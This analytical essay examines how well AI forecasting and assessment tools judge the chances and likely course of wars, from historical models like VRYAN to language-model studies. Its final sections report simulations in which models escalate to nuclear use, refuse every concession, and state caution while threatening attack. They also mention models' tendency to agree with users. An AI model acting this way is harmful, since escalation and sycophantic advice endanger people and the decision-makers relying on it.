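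Before the strikes, all the models predicted a fairly quick and clean resolution and treated the American build-up mainly as pressure for a deal. After the first strikes, they still tended to predict that the fighting would ease within weeks. GPT-5.4 predicted tactical de-escalation in one to four weeks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted a move from intense combat to a ceasefire framework in two to eight weeks. By March 6, several models predicted a pause in the fighting within a month or two but no lasting settlement for much longer.

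The later forecasts look better than the early ones. By mid-May, according to The Economist's *Cloudy, with a chance of revolt* (2026), an uneasy truce held, yet in late November Iran was still striking American forces. The early optimism matters more for decisions to go to war, because leaders consult forecasts of how long a war will last before the first strike. At that stage the models had the least evidence and expected the easiest ending.

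### When past wars are a poor guide

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model learned from and those it is used on. It affects all forecasting to some extent, but war forecasting especially, most obviously because new weapons appear. The Correlates of War list stops before small drones became a mass weapon, so a model trained on it would have no data on whether they help attackers more than defenders. Its forecasts would have to rest on a guess or on the assumption that both gain equally.

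Language models have an advantage here because they can take into account reasons why a precedent no longer applies. When Li and colleagues asked whether the first strikes on Iran would lead to a broader campaign, they gave the models news articles describing a 12-day war in June 2025, after which Iran had held back. Several models generated arguments that the earlier war was a poor guide because Iran's leaders had now survived one attack and would be less cautious. Those arguments were right, but a leader could just as easily reject a sound precedent because of a similar argument.

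Unlike the weather, opponents also adapt to forecasts. Suppose a model has learned that armies set up field hospitals shortly before they attack. An enemy that discovers this can hide its hospitals before a real attack or set them up as a bluff. A forecast can also change the outcome without any deception. If a warning leads the threatened state to reinforce its border and the attacker gives up, the warning will be recorded as a false alarm even though it prevented a war. A model retrained on that record would learn to ignore a valid sign.

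A less obvious problem is that past wars are a selected sample of disputes. In Fearon's bargaining model, two states that agree about who would win can normally settle, so wars tend to come from disputes in which the two sides disagreed about this. The list of past wars leaves out the disputes in which one side saw that it would lose and gave way.

A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose there are 100 disputes in which one state has five times the forces of the other. In 90 of them, the weaker state has no hidden advantage, and the stronger would win a war 95 percent of the time. In the other 10, the weaker state has something that a count of forces misses, such as high morale or a secret promise of weapons, and the stronger would win only 40 percent of the time. Across all 100, the stronger state's chance of winning averages about 90 percent. But most of the weaker states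 with no advantage give way. If only five of them fight, along with all 10 that have an advantage, the stronger state can expect to win about 58 percent of the 15 wars.

An AI adviser that simulated every such dispute would give the stronger state a 90 percent chance. That figure is accurate for the average dispute but far too high for the disputes that become wars. A model trained only on real wars would give about 58 percent, which is too low against an opponent that is about to concede. Neither figure is a good answer for a leader who asks what will happen if he issues an ultimatum and the other side refuses. The effect is weaker when wars begin for other reasons, such as fear of a rising rival. Nobody can measure it directly, because the wars that states avoided have no results.

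### The forecasts of a quick Russian victory

Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, human forecasters predicted fairly well whether the war would begin but very badly how it would go. On Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, the crowd's estimate of the chance of an invasion rose from 49 percent on February 2, three weeks before the invasion, to 83 percent on February 21, according to the political commentator Richard Hanania. But this was a short-range forecast, and the users had plenty of evidence because Russia had massed its troops on the border.

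Many military and political analysts expected Ukraine to collapse. Veridica's *Kyiv will fall within 72 hours!* (2026) reviews the failed predictions. CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine War* calls the experts' judgments of the two armies wildly wrong and their certainty as remarkable as the mistake. Hanania thought Putin might have made the same mistake, which would mean it helped cause the war.

These well-known failures were all human forecasts, so they don't show whether a machine would have made the same mistake. *Forecasting fatalities* (2022), the technical report on VIEWS's new model for predicting deaths, is dated May 31, three months after the invasion. It therefore doesn't test what the model would have predicted if Putin had consulted it in January.

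A machine might have helped by giving a wider range of outcomes, since there were few comparable wars to base a forecast on. But a model that scored military strength by counting troops and tanks would probably have favoured Russia too. It would also have had to estimate things that human experts got wrong, such as how well the Russian army would manage its supplies and how hard Ukrainians would fight, and much of its material on these questions would have come from the same experts.

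### How AI forecasters score in 2026

AI has improved very quickly at forecasting ordinary events. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that superforecasters were still clearly ahead. GPT-4.5, the best model in the sample, had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, so lower is better.

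By July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically level with the superforecasters, the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi's system, which searches for news and combines the forecasts of several models, ranked above the median superforecast on questions from prediction markets and similar platforms. Many of those questions concern one-off political events. Other ForecastBench questions cover figures in regular data series, including counts of violent events in ongoing conflicts.

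Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters last answered the benchmark's questions in 2024, so the AI systems are being compared with a two-year-old performance. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute lists the same caveat and has planned a new human round. A direct contest supports the institute's conclusion. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters on Metaculus beat the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points.

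It is less clear how far this skill extends to war. Li and colleagues tested models on 42 questions about the first week of the Iran war. They scored the models as one minus the average gap between the stated probability and the result, so always answering 50 percent would score 0.50. The models averaged 0.72. They did best on economic effects such as energy prices, at 0.79, and scored 0.67 both on how the war would widen and on political signals and leadership. They averaged 0.55 on three questions from after nine countries had become involved, such as whether more would join.

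The measure also rewards overconfidence, which is a serious flaw. If an event has a 70 percent chance of happening, a forecast of 70 percent will score 0.58 on average, while a forecast of 100 percent will score 0.70. The Brier score, where lower is better, favours the 70 percent forecast, at 0.21 against 0.30. A defence ministry that used the first measure to choose between AI advisers would tend to pick the most overconfident one. Li and colleagues recognise that bolder answers can inflate the scores, and they treat the numbers as secondary to their reading of the models' arguments.

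### Why skill on ordinary questions may not carry over

People can forecast many ordinary events well. *The knowability of the future* examined about a million prediction-market contracts and found that events happened about as often as the market odds implied. But an average over a million contracts is weak evidence of accuracy on the rarest events, because even very large errors about them barely affect the score. Suppose the true chance of a war is 0.1 percent and a model puts it at 1 percent. This tenfold overestimate adds about 0.00008 to the model's expected Brier score, which is about 1/250 of the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters.

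Comparing the model's forecasts with events would not expose the error quickly either. If the model gave a 1 percent chance of war to each of 100 separate disputes and none of them led to war, that would be unsurprising whether the true chance was 0.1 percent or 1 percent. A single outcome is even weaker evidence of a model's accuracy. When The Economist asked RAND, an American think tank, to run its new AI forecasting system on Iran in May 2026, the system gave a 20 percent chance that the regime would collapse or be replaced by the end of the year. The regime's survival would not prove that forecast wrong.

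On ForecastBench's market questions, AI systems can also see the current market price, which already pools many people's judgments. That help might be missing in a war, since a secret plan to attack has no market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by August 11 had done worse than the price they were shown, and that none had reliably beaten it.

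Leaders deciding whether to go to war also need answers to conditional questions, such as "If we attack, will they surrender within a month?", rather than only ordinary forecasting questions, such as "Will there be a war this year?" Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Researchers he spoke to expected this skill to improve gradually and thought the systems were still worse at it than top superforecasters. A new test was under way.

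Even a correct conditional forecast might not show a leader what an attack would achieve. States usually attack when they already have some advantage, so enemies may surrender more often after attacks partly because they were already weak. Separating the effect of the attack from the conditions that led to it requires a causal forecast. Nobody can check one directly, because a war cannot be run twice, once with the attack and once without. The institute's researchers are using a computer strategy game, Freeciv, in which they can reload a saved position and change a single decision. This is a sensible way to study the problem, though real wars lack the fixed rules of a game.

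Consulting several models is a weak safeguard because they tend to make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between pairs of models, where 1 would mean their errors always moved together. If three advisers made equally large but unrelated errors, averaging their forecasts would reduce the typical error by 42 percent. At a correlation of 0.77, it would reduce it by only about 8 percent. Some of this correlation comes from events that surprised everyone, so human forecasters' errors would be correlated too. But a leader who heard the same answer from three models might mistake it for three independent opinions.

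Combining forecasts can improve accuracy when the models behind them really differ. In an earlier VIEWS competition, which covered changes in conflict deaths from August 2020 to March 2021, the combined forecast of many different models was significantly better than the average individual model's, according to PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition*. Those teams had built their models in different ways, while the leading chatbots learn from much the same text.

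### Prediction and judgment

Before ChatGPT, the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay argued in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) that better machine prediction would make human judgment more important. They treat AI as a way to make statistical prediction cheaper. When something becomes cheaper, the things people use with it become more valuable, as cheap printers raise the demand for ink. Prediction needs good data, and acting on it needs judgment, by which they mean deciding what matters and what risks are worth taking. In *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, they give the example of a machine that predicts rain. A person still has to decide whether staying dry is worth the trouble of carrying an umbrella.

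Companies such as Amazon and FedEx have gained from AI because they have plenty of data and a clear idea of what they want to predict. Goldfarb and Lindsay think that armed forces at war may have neither. They describe the overall effect of easier prediction on decisions as "indeterminate", since organisations will make more predictions but will not always perform better.

The forecasts a leader needs before a war depend on human judgement as well as calculation. An AI system can quickly count the victories in ten past wars, but people must decide whether those wars are the right comparison, whether occupying the capital counts as victory, and whether an 80 percent chance is good enough. Overconfident people can make all three choices in ways that favour going to war. Even if the system then calculates correctly, their bias will be harder to see than if they had simply guessed, because it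 entered before the calculation began.

According to a CSIS article, the line between machine analysis and human judgment is likely to blur as commanders come to depend on AI, which would make Goldfarb and Lindsay's division of labour harder to maintain. Software that produces courses of action already crosses that line. To rank an immediate strike above a month of negotiation, a program has to weigh the risk of losing a war against the drawbacks of waiting. An official who accepts the ranking accepts that judgment along with the forecast, perhaps without noticing it.

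## Machine assessments of the military balance

Past wars give a government little evidence about the next one, so its planners usually compare the forces that would fight it. They do this to estimate the military balance, which is the relative ability of two sides to win a war against each other. Staffs made these estimates with pencil and paper long before they had computers, and almost every step requires human judgment.

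### How a count of tanks becomes a forecast

Suppose country A is considering an invasion of country B. A's analysts first decide which forces to count. They might count tanks and leave out fuel lorries, though an army cannot advance far without fuel. They then weight these forces, perhaps treating one new tank as worth two old ones, and assume a scenario, such as a surprise attack in dry weather while B's allies stay out. An exchange model calculates how quickly the two forces would destroy each other, and the analysts report a number, such as A's expected losses or its chance of winning.

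The English engineer Frederick Lanchester published the best-known exchange model in 1914 to illustrate the advantage of concentrating forces. It assumes that every unit can fire at the enemy throughout the battle, so each side's losses depend on how many enemy units are still fighting. If side A has x units that each destroy a enemy units per day, and side B has y units that each destroy b, then A loses b × y units per day and B loses a × x. The quantities ax² and by² both fall at the rate of 2abxy, so the gap between them never changes. If ax² is larger at the start, A will have units left when B has none.

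Under Lanchester's square law, a force's strength is the effectiveness of its units multiplied by the square of their number. Doubling an army's size makes it four times as strong, so an army outnumbered two to one needs units four times as effective to fight on even terms.

In the table, A has 1,000 tanks and B has 800. Only the assumed effectiveness of B's tanks changes.

| Effectiveness of one B tank (A's = 1) | A's strength | B's strength | Winner | Winner's remaining tanks |
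|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1,000,000 | 640,000 | A | 600 |
| 1.5 | 1,000,000 | 960,000 | A | 200 |
| 1.6 | 1,000,000 | 1,024,000 | B | 122 |
| 2.0 | 1,000,000 | 1,280,000 | B | 374 |

The predicted winner changes from A to B when the assumed effectiveness of B's tanks relative to A's rises from 1.5 to 1.6. B's tanks might well be more effective, since defenders can fire from prepared positions, but nobody can measure that advantage so precisely before a war. If A's staff assumes 1.5 and B's assumes 1.6, each will forecast its own victory from identical tank counts, so mutual optimism can arise even when neither side has secret information.

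The law also has a poor record against historical data. Johnson (1990), in *Lanchester's Square Law in Theory and Practice*, a US Army study, concluded that it had failed most tests. Hartley and Helmbold (1995) tried it on the Inchon–Seoul campaign of the Korean War and found that no single pair of effectiveness figures fitted. The law fitted when they split the campaign into three battles, with new figures every six or seven days, but a model in which each side lost a constant number of men fitted just as well. The law does fit some battles, including Iwo Jima in 1945, but there analysts took the effectiveness figures from the battle's own casualties, whereas a planner has to choose them before the fighting starts.

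According to the Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016), developers built versions of Lanchester's law into official ground combat models in the late 1960s and early 1970s without testing it rigorously. The evidence for the law is poor, and simpler force-ratio models are no better supported. One common rule holds that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength. The Dupuy Institute tested a version of this rule from the research organisation RAND that predicts the force ratio at which the two sides lose equal shares of their troops. Only one of 628 data points from past battles came close to the prediction.

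The political scientist Stephen Biddle explained such failures in *Military Power* (2004) by arguing that how an army uses its forces often matters more than how many it has or how advanced its weapons are. Since the First World War, armies have survived modern firepower by spreading out, using cover, combining different arms and keeping reserves in depth. In March 1918, the Germans broke through British lines with only a modest advantage in numbers on the Western Front as a whole. In July 1944, the British attacked near Caen with far more tanks and aircraft than the Germans had, but failed to break through a deep defence.

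In Lanchester's formula, all of this has to go into the effectiveness figures. Analysts can count the forces on each side, but they have to guess these figures, which may decide the war. An overconfident staff can therefore get the answer it expects without miscounting anything.

### Scoring control in Vietnam

The Hamlet Evaluation System turned such guesses into scores on a large scale. The United States introduced it in January 1967, at the request of the secretary of defense, to measure how far South Vietnam's government controlled the countryside. Each month, American district advisers graded every hamlet in their districts against standard military, political, economic and social criteria. The forms went to provincial headquarters for review and then to a computer in Saigon. In *Sensing, Territory, Population*, Belcher describes the advisers as "embodied sensors" because their job was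 to convert what they saw of village life into machine-readable data.

The army paid for an early check, *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (Pool, Fowler and colleagues, 1968). The researchers interviewed advisers in 40 districts in 1967. In 28 of those districts, Vietnamese interviewers separately questioned 543 residents and 66 officials from 106 hamlets. The researchers used the answers to grade the hamlets again, then compared the new grades with the original ones. They expressed agreement as a correlation, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

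The advisers' security grades had a correlation of 0.53 with grades based on interviews with hamlet chiefs. Their development grades, which covered matters such as schools, welfare and the government's response to villagers' wishes, had a correlation of 0.30 with the grades based on those interviews and 0.14 with the researchers' own grades. The advisers' overall grades had almost no correlation (0.07) with grades based on what ordinary villagers said. These two sets of grades were within one letter of each other in 69 percent of hamlets, but chance alone would have produced 67 percent.

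Pool and colleagues still judged the system "basically sound" for tracking the country as a whole. They found no sign that advisers inflated grades over their tours. Advisers were more optimistic than other observers about development, but not about security. However, the study tested whether observers agreed with one another, and the researchers were clear that they had no independent measure of the truth. They also interviewed no one in hamlets with the two worst ratings, because it was too dangerous. In seven of the 11 districts that advisers considered least secure, they visited fewer than 60 percent of the hamlets they graded. Advisers therefore had the least information where the enemy was probably strongest, but the form required them to grade every hamlet.

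The score could also be right about hamlets and still mislead a reader about the war, because it measured control of villages and not the enemy's ability to gather troops for an attack on cities. In early January 1968, the office of Robert Komer, the American ambassador in charge of pacification, listed 67.3 percent of South Vietnam's people as living in relatively secure areas, according to the newspaper report *Control Of 1.1m Civilians Lost*. At the end of that month, communist forces launched the Tet offensive against cities and towns across the country, and the figure then fell to 61 percent. A leader who had relied on the early January figure to judge whether the enemy could mount such an attack would have been badly surprised.

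CNA, an American research organisation, lists the system, body counts and a series of statistical reports as the three main ways Robert McNamara's Pentagon measured progress. By the end of the war, defence leaders had lost faith in the whole effort. The hamlet data still had some value. *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam* later used them to show that killings of civilians depended on how much territory each side held. Many individual errors can average out in a study of patterns across thousands of hamlets, but a government deciding on war has only one case. The system also tracked a war the United States was already fighting, so it is evidence about how scores form and what they leave out, and only indirectly about decisions to start wars.

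### The Soviet model that warned of attack

The Soviet Union used a computer model to assess its balance of power with the United States, a question much closer to the use of force. The KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, developed the model in the mid-1970s and put it into use in 1979. It was called VRYAN, a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack". The fullest public account is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that the US government later declassified in part.

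According to the review, the model combined 40,000 weighted items of military, political and economic data. Its designers reportedly chose factors they thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees fed it new data, and the Politburo, the Soviet leadership, reportedly received monthly results. The model set American power at 100. Its experts believed the Soviet Union would be safe from a nuclear first strike at 60, though they preferred 70 for a margin of safety, and they considered 40 seriously dangerous. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45.

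A score like that depends heavily on its weights. In a much simpler index, the Soviet Union might score 60 for military power and 30 for its economy. If the two count equally, the overall score is 45. If the economy counts twice as much, the score is 40, and the index rates the country as in danger although the country itself has not changed. Nobody outside the programme knows how much the real score would have changed if its 40,000 weights had been adjusted in a similar way.

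VRYAN measured relative power, and a low score meant danger only because KGB analysts assumed that a much stronger United States might attack. This assumption mattered more than the weights. Many senior KGB specialists reportedly doubted parts of the leadership's view of American policy, but they agreed on this premise. The scores could show that the Soviet Union was falling behind, and every drop then looked like evidence of an approaching attack.

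In 1981 the KGB's chairman, Yuri Andropov, told a conference of KGB officers that the new American administration was preparing for war. He ordered Soviet intelligence stations abroad to look for signs of a surprise strike, in what was called Operation RYAN. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reports that arbitrary deadlines led to badly designed instructions for these stations. The CIA (1997), in a monograph on the war scare, found that the KGB abandoned caution and proper tradecraft when collecting information, and that memories of Germany's surprise attack in 1941 influenced the operation. An officer ordered to find preparations for war will tend to report things that look like them, and headquarters may then treat those reports as independent support for the computer's warning.

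Unlike assessments that encourage hope of victory, VRYAN thus reinforced fear of attack. In the simple bargaining model, such fear should favour peace, because a pessimistic government settles more readily. But according to Soviet military doctrine, the side that launched massed nuclear strikes first would have an overwhelming advantage. A government that expects to be attacked and believes in striking first has a reason to start a war even if it has no confidence that it would win.

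The Board found no evidence that the Politburo had made war plans based on the model, and could not tell how far it shaped the leaders' thinking. It suspected that the numbers were persuasive because almost all the top leaders had trained as engineers. The CIA monograph adds that the Kremlin exploited the scare for domestic political purposes, so some of the public alarm may have been for show. The model may also have been right about Soviet weakness, though the leaders could still have misread American intentions. American simulations suggested that after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed.

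### What machine learning changes

Machine learning lets analysts use far more data than the KGB's 200 clerks could enter, and update an assessment within minutes. In older models, someone had to specify that one side's tank was worth 1.5 of the other's. A neural network instead learns how to weigh forces from examples, and what it learns is spread across so many parameters that a critic may find no single figure to dispute.

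The new software can still learn only from recorded data. If a database has no information on training, the network must give the same score to two armies with the same equipment and numbers, even if one trains much better. The network also processes official assumptions as if they were facts. For example, a defence ministry's files may list an enemy's brigades as unready because of an honest error or because an official chose a convenient estimate.

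Software can reduce the bias towards what is easy to count by finding indirect measures of things that are hard to observe. Stanley McChrystal, who commanded American forces in Afghanistan, gives an example in The National's *Did AI predict the Wagner rebellion* (2023). His staff tracked the Taliban in the south partly through fruit prices, because bribes at checkpoints on the road to Pakistan's cold stores raised those prices. A program could follow thousands of such prices. But fuel costs or a bad harvest can also raise fruit prices, so someone has to know why a measure worked to notice when it stops working.

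*Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) proposes that the United States and Britain go further and quantify leaders' intentions, grievances and biases. The Vietnamese experience suggests that such measures could be unreliable. The advisers' grades matched other observers' less well on development, including schools and welfare, than on security, and a leader's grievances are harder to observe than a school. In the proposal's final stage, a simulation would run thousands of times to find the different ways a conflict might break out. This could reveal possibilities that analysts had missed, but repeating a simulation does not correct a bad assumption. Suppose A's staff repeats the tank battle 10,000 times, drawing the effectiveness of B's tanks uniformly from between 1.3 and 1.5. A wins every time. If the staff widens the range to between 1.4 and 1.8, A wins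 only about 41 percent of the battles. A won every battle in the first set only because of the range the staff chose, although 10,000 wins would look like overwhelming evidence.

### Two tools that predicted attacks

AI's best-known successes in this field are in predicting whether an enemy will attack. Bajak (2024) reports in *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* that Rhombus Power, a Silicon Valley company, forecast Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months in advance with 80 percent certainty. Its system draws on more than 5,000 streams of public data in 250 languages, including news and satellite images. The founder told The National that the company noticed unusual activity at certain strategic sites, then identified people there whose purchases and routines suggested they were preparing for a long stay.

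Four months is an impressive lead, given that the Metaculus crowd was still near even odds three weeks before the invasion. The 80 percent figure was the system's confidence in a single forecast, not the share of its forecasts that came true. One success does little to show whether the system forecasts well or was lucky, because the invasion was only 1.6 times as likely if the 80 percent estimate was right as it would have been at even odds. A buyer would need to know how often the system had given 80 percent to attacks that never came, and the public accounts don't include this. Balakrishnan and colleagues call the predictions "reportedly accurate" and concluded in April 2025 that no AI system could consistently predict geopolitical flashpoints with high accuracy.

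A small team of American intelligence officers began work on Raven Sentry, the tool for predicting Taliban attacks, in October 2019, as NATO was reducing its forces in Afghanistan. Silicon Valley experts helped them build a neural network. The Decoder's *AI warning system Raven Sentry* describes how the tool worked. The team noticed that some modern attacks repeated those of the 1980s against Soviet forces, down to the place, time of year and weapons. They trained the network on three databases of past attacks and gave it news, social media posts, weather reports and commercial satellite images. Attacks on district and provincial centres were more likely when it was warmer than 4°C, dry and fairly dark. When enough signs coincided, the system issued a warning, and analysts used these warnings to decide where to point spy satellites or intercept communications.

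By October 2020, Raven Sentry was 70 percent accurate, about as good as human analysts and much faster, according to Colonel Thomas Spahr, who led the project. The figure could mean that 70 percent of warnings preceded an attack or that the system caught 70 percent of attacks, and the earlier example of war alarms showed that these can be very different. Either way, it measures performance on a frequent event in one long war, with many past attacks to learn from. Spahr expected adversaries to learn to feed such systems false data.

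Neither tool estimated who would win. Rhombus's forecast could have been perfect and still not have helped Putin see that Kyiv would hold out. The Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, less than a year after Raven Sentry reached 70 percent accuracy, largely because much of the Afghan army stopped fighting. Data on moonless nights could not have shown that it would. Machine learning works well with records of purchases, movements and weather, but there are few records of an army's willingness to fight until the fighting starts. A tool's success in warning of attacks is therefore no reason for a leader to trust its assessment of the military balance as much.

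### Whether a model is easier to check than a hunch

Defenders of explicit models have a good reply to much of this criticism: a critic can inspect a model but not a general's intuition. Anyone can change one assumption in Lanchester's formula, from 1.5 to 1.6, and see that A no longer wins. Similarly, because advisers in Vietnam had recorded grades for every hamlet, researchers could find out that the security grades were fairly consistent and the development grades were not.

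Outsiders can examine human judgments too, so the contrast is less sharp than this suggests. In 1984, American intelligence estimates stated that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of war. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board later read hundreds of documents, conducted more than 75 interviews and concluded that the estimates had explained away facts that did not fit. But the review took a year and was reported six years after the estimates, whereas a formula can be tested in seconds, before a decision is made.

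Machine learning assessments can be hard to explain, and Balakrishnan and colleagues count ease of explanation as a strength of human ones. Linda Weissgold, a former head of analysis at the CIA, told Bajak that no president would accept being told "the black box just told me so". But human explanations can mislead, since people often give reasons that had little to do with how they reached a view. And a reviewer can test even an opaque network by changing its inputs and seeing how its forecast changes. Testing it thoroughly is difficult, because some errors may appear only when particular inputs change together, and a model with 40,000 inputs, as VRYAN had, has about 800 million pairs of them.

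Such tests also can't show whether an input is true or whether anyone should have asked the question. Even a perfect audit of VRYAN's weights would not have corrected its users' belief that American superiority meant an American attack. An audit is most useful to a leader when it identifies the assumption on which the answer depends. In the tank example, the same calculation produces both "A wins" and "A wins unless B's tanks are more than 1.56 times as effective as ours", but the second version gives a sceptical minister a specific assumption to challenge.

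## What language models advise on the use of force

A military staff that has estimated its chances of winning can also ask a language model whether to fight. To study how models answer, researchers have given them invented crises and asked for a decision or recommendation. In the experiments closest to a decision to start a war, the models relied heavily on the chance of victory stated in the prompt, so their advice was only as sound as that estimate.

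### How much the odds of victory count

In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) asked six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to rate their support for a military intervention from 0 to 100. He described each intervention by seven features, each either high or low, which gives 128 combinations. Each model rated every combination ten times, for a total of 7,680 answers. The table shows how many points the average rating rose or fell when one feature changed from low to high.

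| Feature changed from low to high | All six models | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic support | +14.3 | +22.7 | +1.5 |
| Probability of victory | +12.6 | +20.7 | +2.8 |
| Civilian casualties at home | −6.4 | −8.6 | −1.4 |
| International sanctions | −5.8 | −11.1 | −1.0 |
| Foreign civilian casualties | −5.8 | −7.8 | −1.7 |
| Economic shock | −4.7 | −6.8 | −0.8 |
| Military casualties | −3.7 | −5.4 | −0.6 |

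Across the six models, good odds of victory raised support about twice as much as the most influential drawback lowered it. Average support for war was low, with a mean rating of 19 across the models and only 3 for GPT-5. But GPT-5's mean rating rose to 20 when Chupilkin added a sentence to the prompt, which had given no reason to fight, stating that the goal was to prevent mass atrocities. Defending an ally produced almost the same result, while securing strategic interests in a great-power competition left the rating at 3. The odds of victory had the largest effect under all four of the goals he tried. Governments rarely propose a war without claiming a good cause, so the ratings with a stated goal are probably the better guide to the advice a leader would get.

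The pattern mostly held in newer models. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, whether to launch a full-scale war to force another government to change its policy. This version varied five features, giving 32 combinations, each again run ten times. The probability of success mattered most for 17 of the models and civilian deaths for the other three. Domestic support mattered less than civilian deaths this time.

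### How an optimistic estimate becomes advice

Leaders and their advisers should weigh the odds of success, but these models were given the odds as a finding, with no evidence they could check. If a staff calls its chances high when the evidence supports calling them low, that error would add 12.6 points to the support for intervention, based on the averages for the six models. A warning of both high military casualties and high foreign civilian casualties would subtract only 9.4 points.

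A careful adviser would ask how reliable the staff's estimates usually are. For example, a war might be worth fighting only if the chance of victory is above 70 percent. If a staff as overconfident as the officials in Friedman's NATO survey puts the chance at 90 percent when its record supports only 57 percent, an adviser who accepts the estimate will recommend a war that the corrected estimate would rule out.

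Chupilkin's experiments don't show whether a model would make that correction, because the prompts included no record of past estimates and asked only for a score. He also didn't test how models respond to small differences in the odds of victory, though he did vary two other features numerically. GPT-5 mini's support fell steadily as foreign civilian deaths rose, reaching zero at 100,000 deaths, but the size of the economic shock made no measurable difference to either model he tested. A model that ignores the size of an economic shock might also treat a 60 percent chance of victory much like an 80 percent chance.

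The experiments show that models can pass on an error. This does not by itself make the error larger, because a government whose adviser accepts its inflated estimate demands no more in a negotiation than it would have anyway. The harm grows if officials then treat the advice as independent support for their own forecast, and models' tendency to agree with their users makes this more likely.

Asking a second model may not expose the problem. The six models ranked the seven features in similar orders, with an average pairwise correlation of 0.78. Chupilkin considers three explanations: the models may reflect what people write about foreign policy, their developers' training may have shaped the ranking, or large models may arrive at a common way of reasoning. He doubts the first because he would expect public writing to emphasize civilian harm more. Whatever the reason, two staffs with equally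 optimistic forecasts would probably get similar advice from different companies' models.

### Simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have more often let models play out a crisis over many turns. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) drew attention to the subject. In that study, five models each ran eight imaginary nations through a 14-day crisis. All five escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base escalated the most, and *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) points out that it was the only one not trained on human feedback. Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China and found the models more aggressive. Much stronger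 models tested since then still escalate in many simulations, but how far they go depends on the rules, the wording of the prompt and the model.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers. On each turn, the two opposing models assessed the situation and forecast each other's next move. Each then announced what it intended to do and secretly chose an action, which could differ, from a list that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Tactical nuclear weapons, meaning those for use against forces in the disputed area, appeared in 95 percent of the games. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times only because the game randomly escalated some actions to simulate accidents. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list.

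Time pressure seemed to have a large effect. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of those with one. Payne concedes that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios in which they appeared. Still, a model that looks restrained in a test without a deadline may advise differently when staff tell it that the chance to act is about to disappear, a common argument for starting a war.

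The rules of the game explain part of the escalation. On each turn, the side that took the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, so a player who made a concession would usually have lost territory. A large enough lead won the game. The models could see the results of earlier turns, so they could learn that force was rewarded. GPT-5.2 was restrained in the games without deadlines and lost every one it played against another model. In a real nuclear crisis, the losses could easily exceed the value of the territory, which would make restraint the better choice. The games show that the models will use nuclear weapons when force is rewarded, but they are much weaker evidence of what the models would recommend to a president.

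Payne's records of the models' forecasts are better evidence about overconfidence. He scored actions on a scale that reached 450 at tactical nuclear use and 1,000 at all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 expected more restraint than it met, forecasting its opponents' actions 43 points too low on average. Gemini's forecasts were 55 points too high and Claude's were nearly right on average, so the models had no common bias towards optimism. But Claude's forecast failed badly in one game where it had almost won with two turns left. Claude, mistaking restraint for weakness as a human leader might, wrote that GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat was a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won.

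In another game, Claude wrote that it might be giving too little weight to the risks of escalation, then threatened a strategic nuclear attack on the same turn. Officials who read a caveat like this in an AI briefing may assume that the recommendation already accounts for it, but in this case it did not.

### When models recommend instead of play

Payne's models made their own decisions instead of advising a person. He told Axios that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos" but that models already advise human strategists (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). Testing what models recommend is therefore closer to actual use than testing what they decide.

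In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight models and collected about 380,000 responses. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In those 76, the model recommended one of five options to a real nuclear-armed state: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The researchers gave each model every prompt five times and shuffled the order of the options.

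The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 percent (Baidu's ERNIE) to 23 percent (Zhipu's GLM) of their answers. Nearly all of these recommendations were for threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers, and was also the most likely to recommend no escalation. These figures are far below the 95 percent in Payne's games, although both studies included GPT-5.2.

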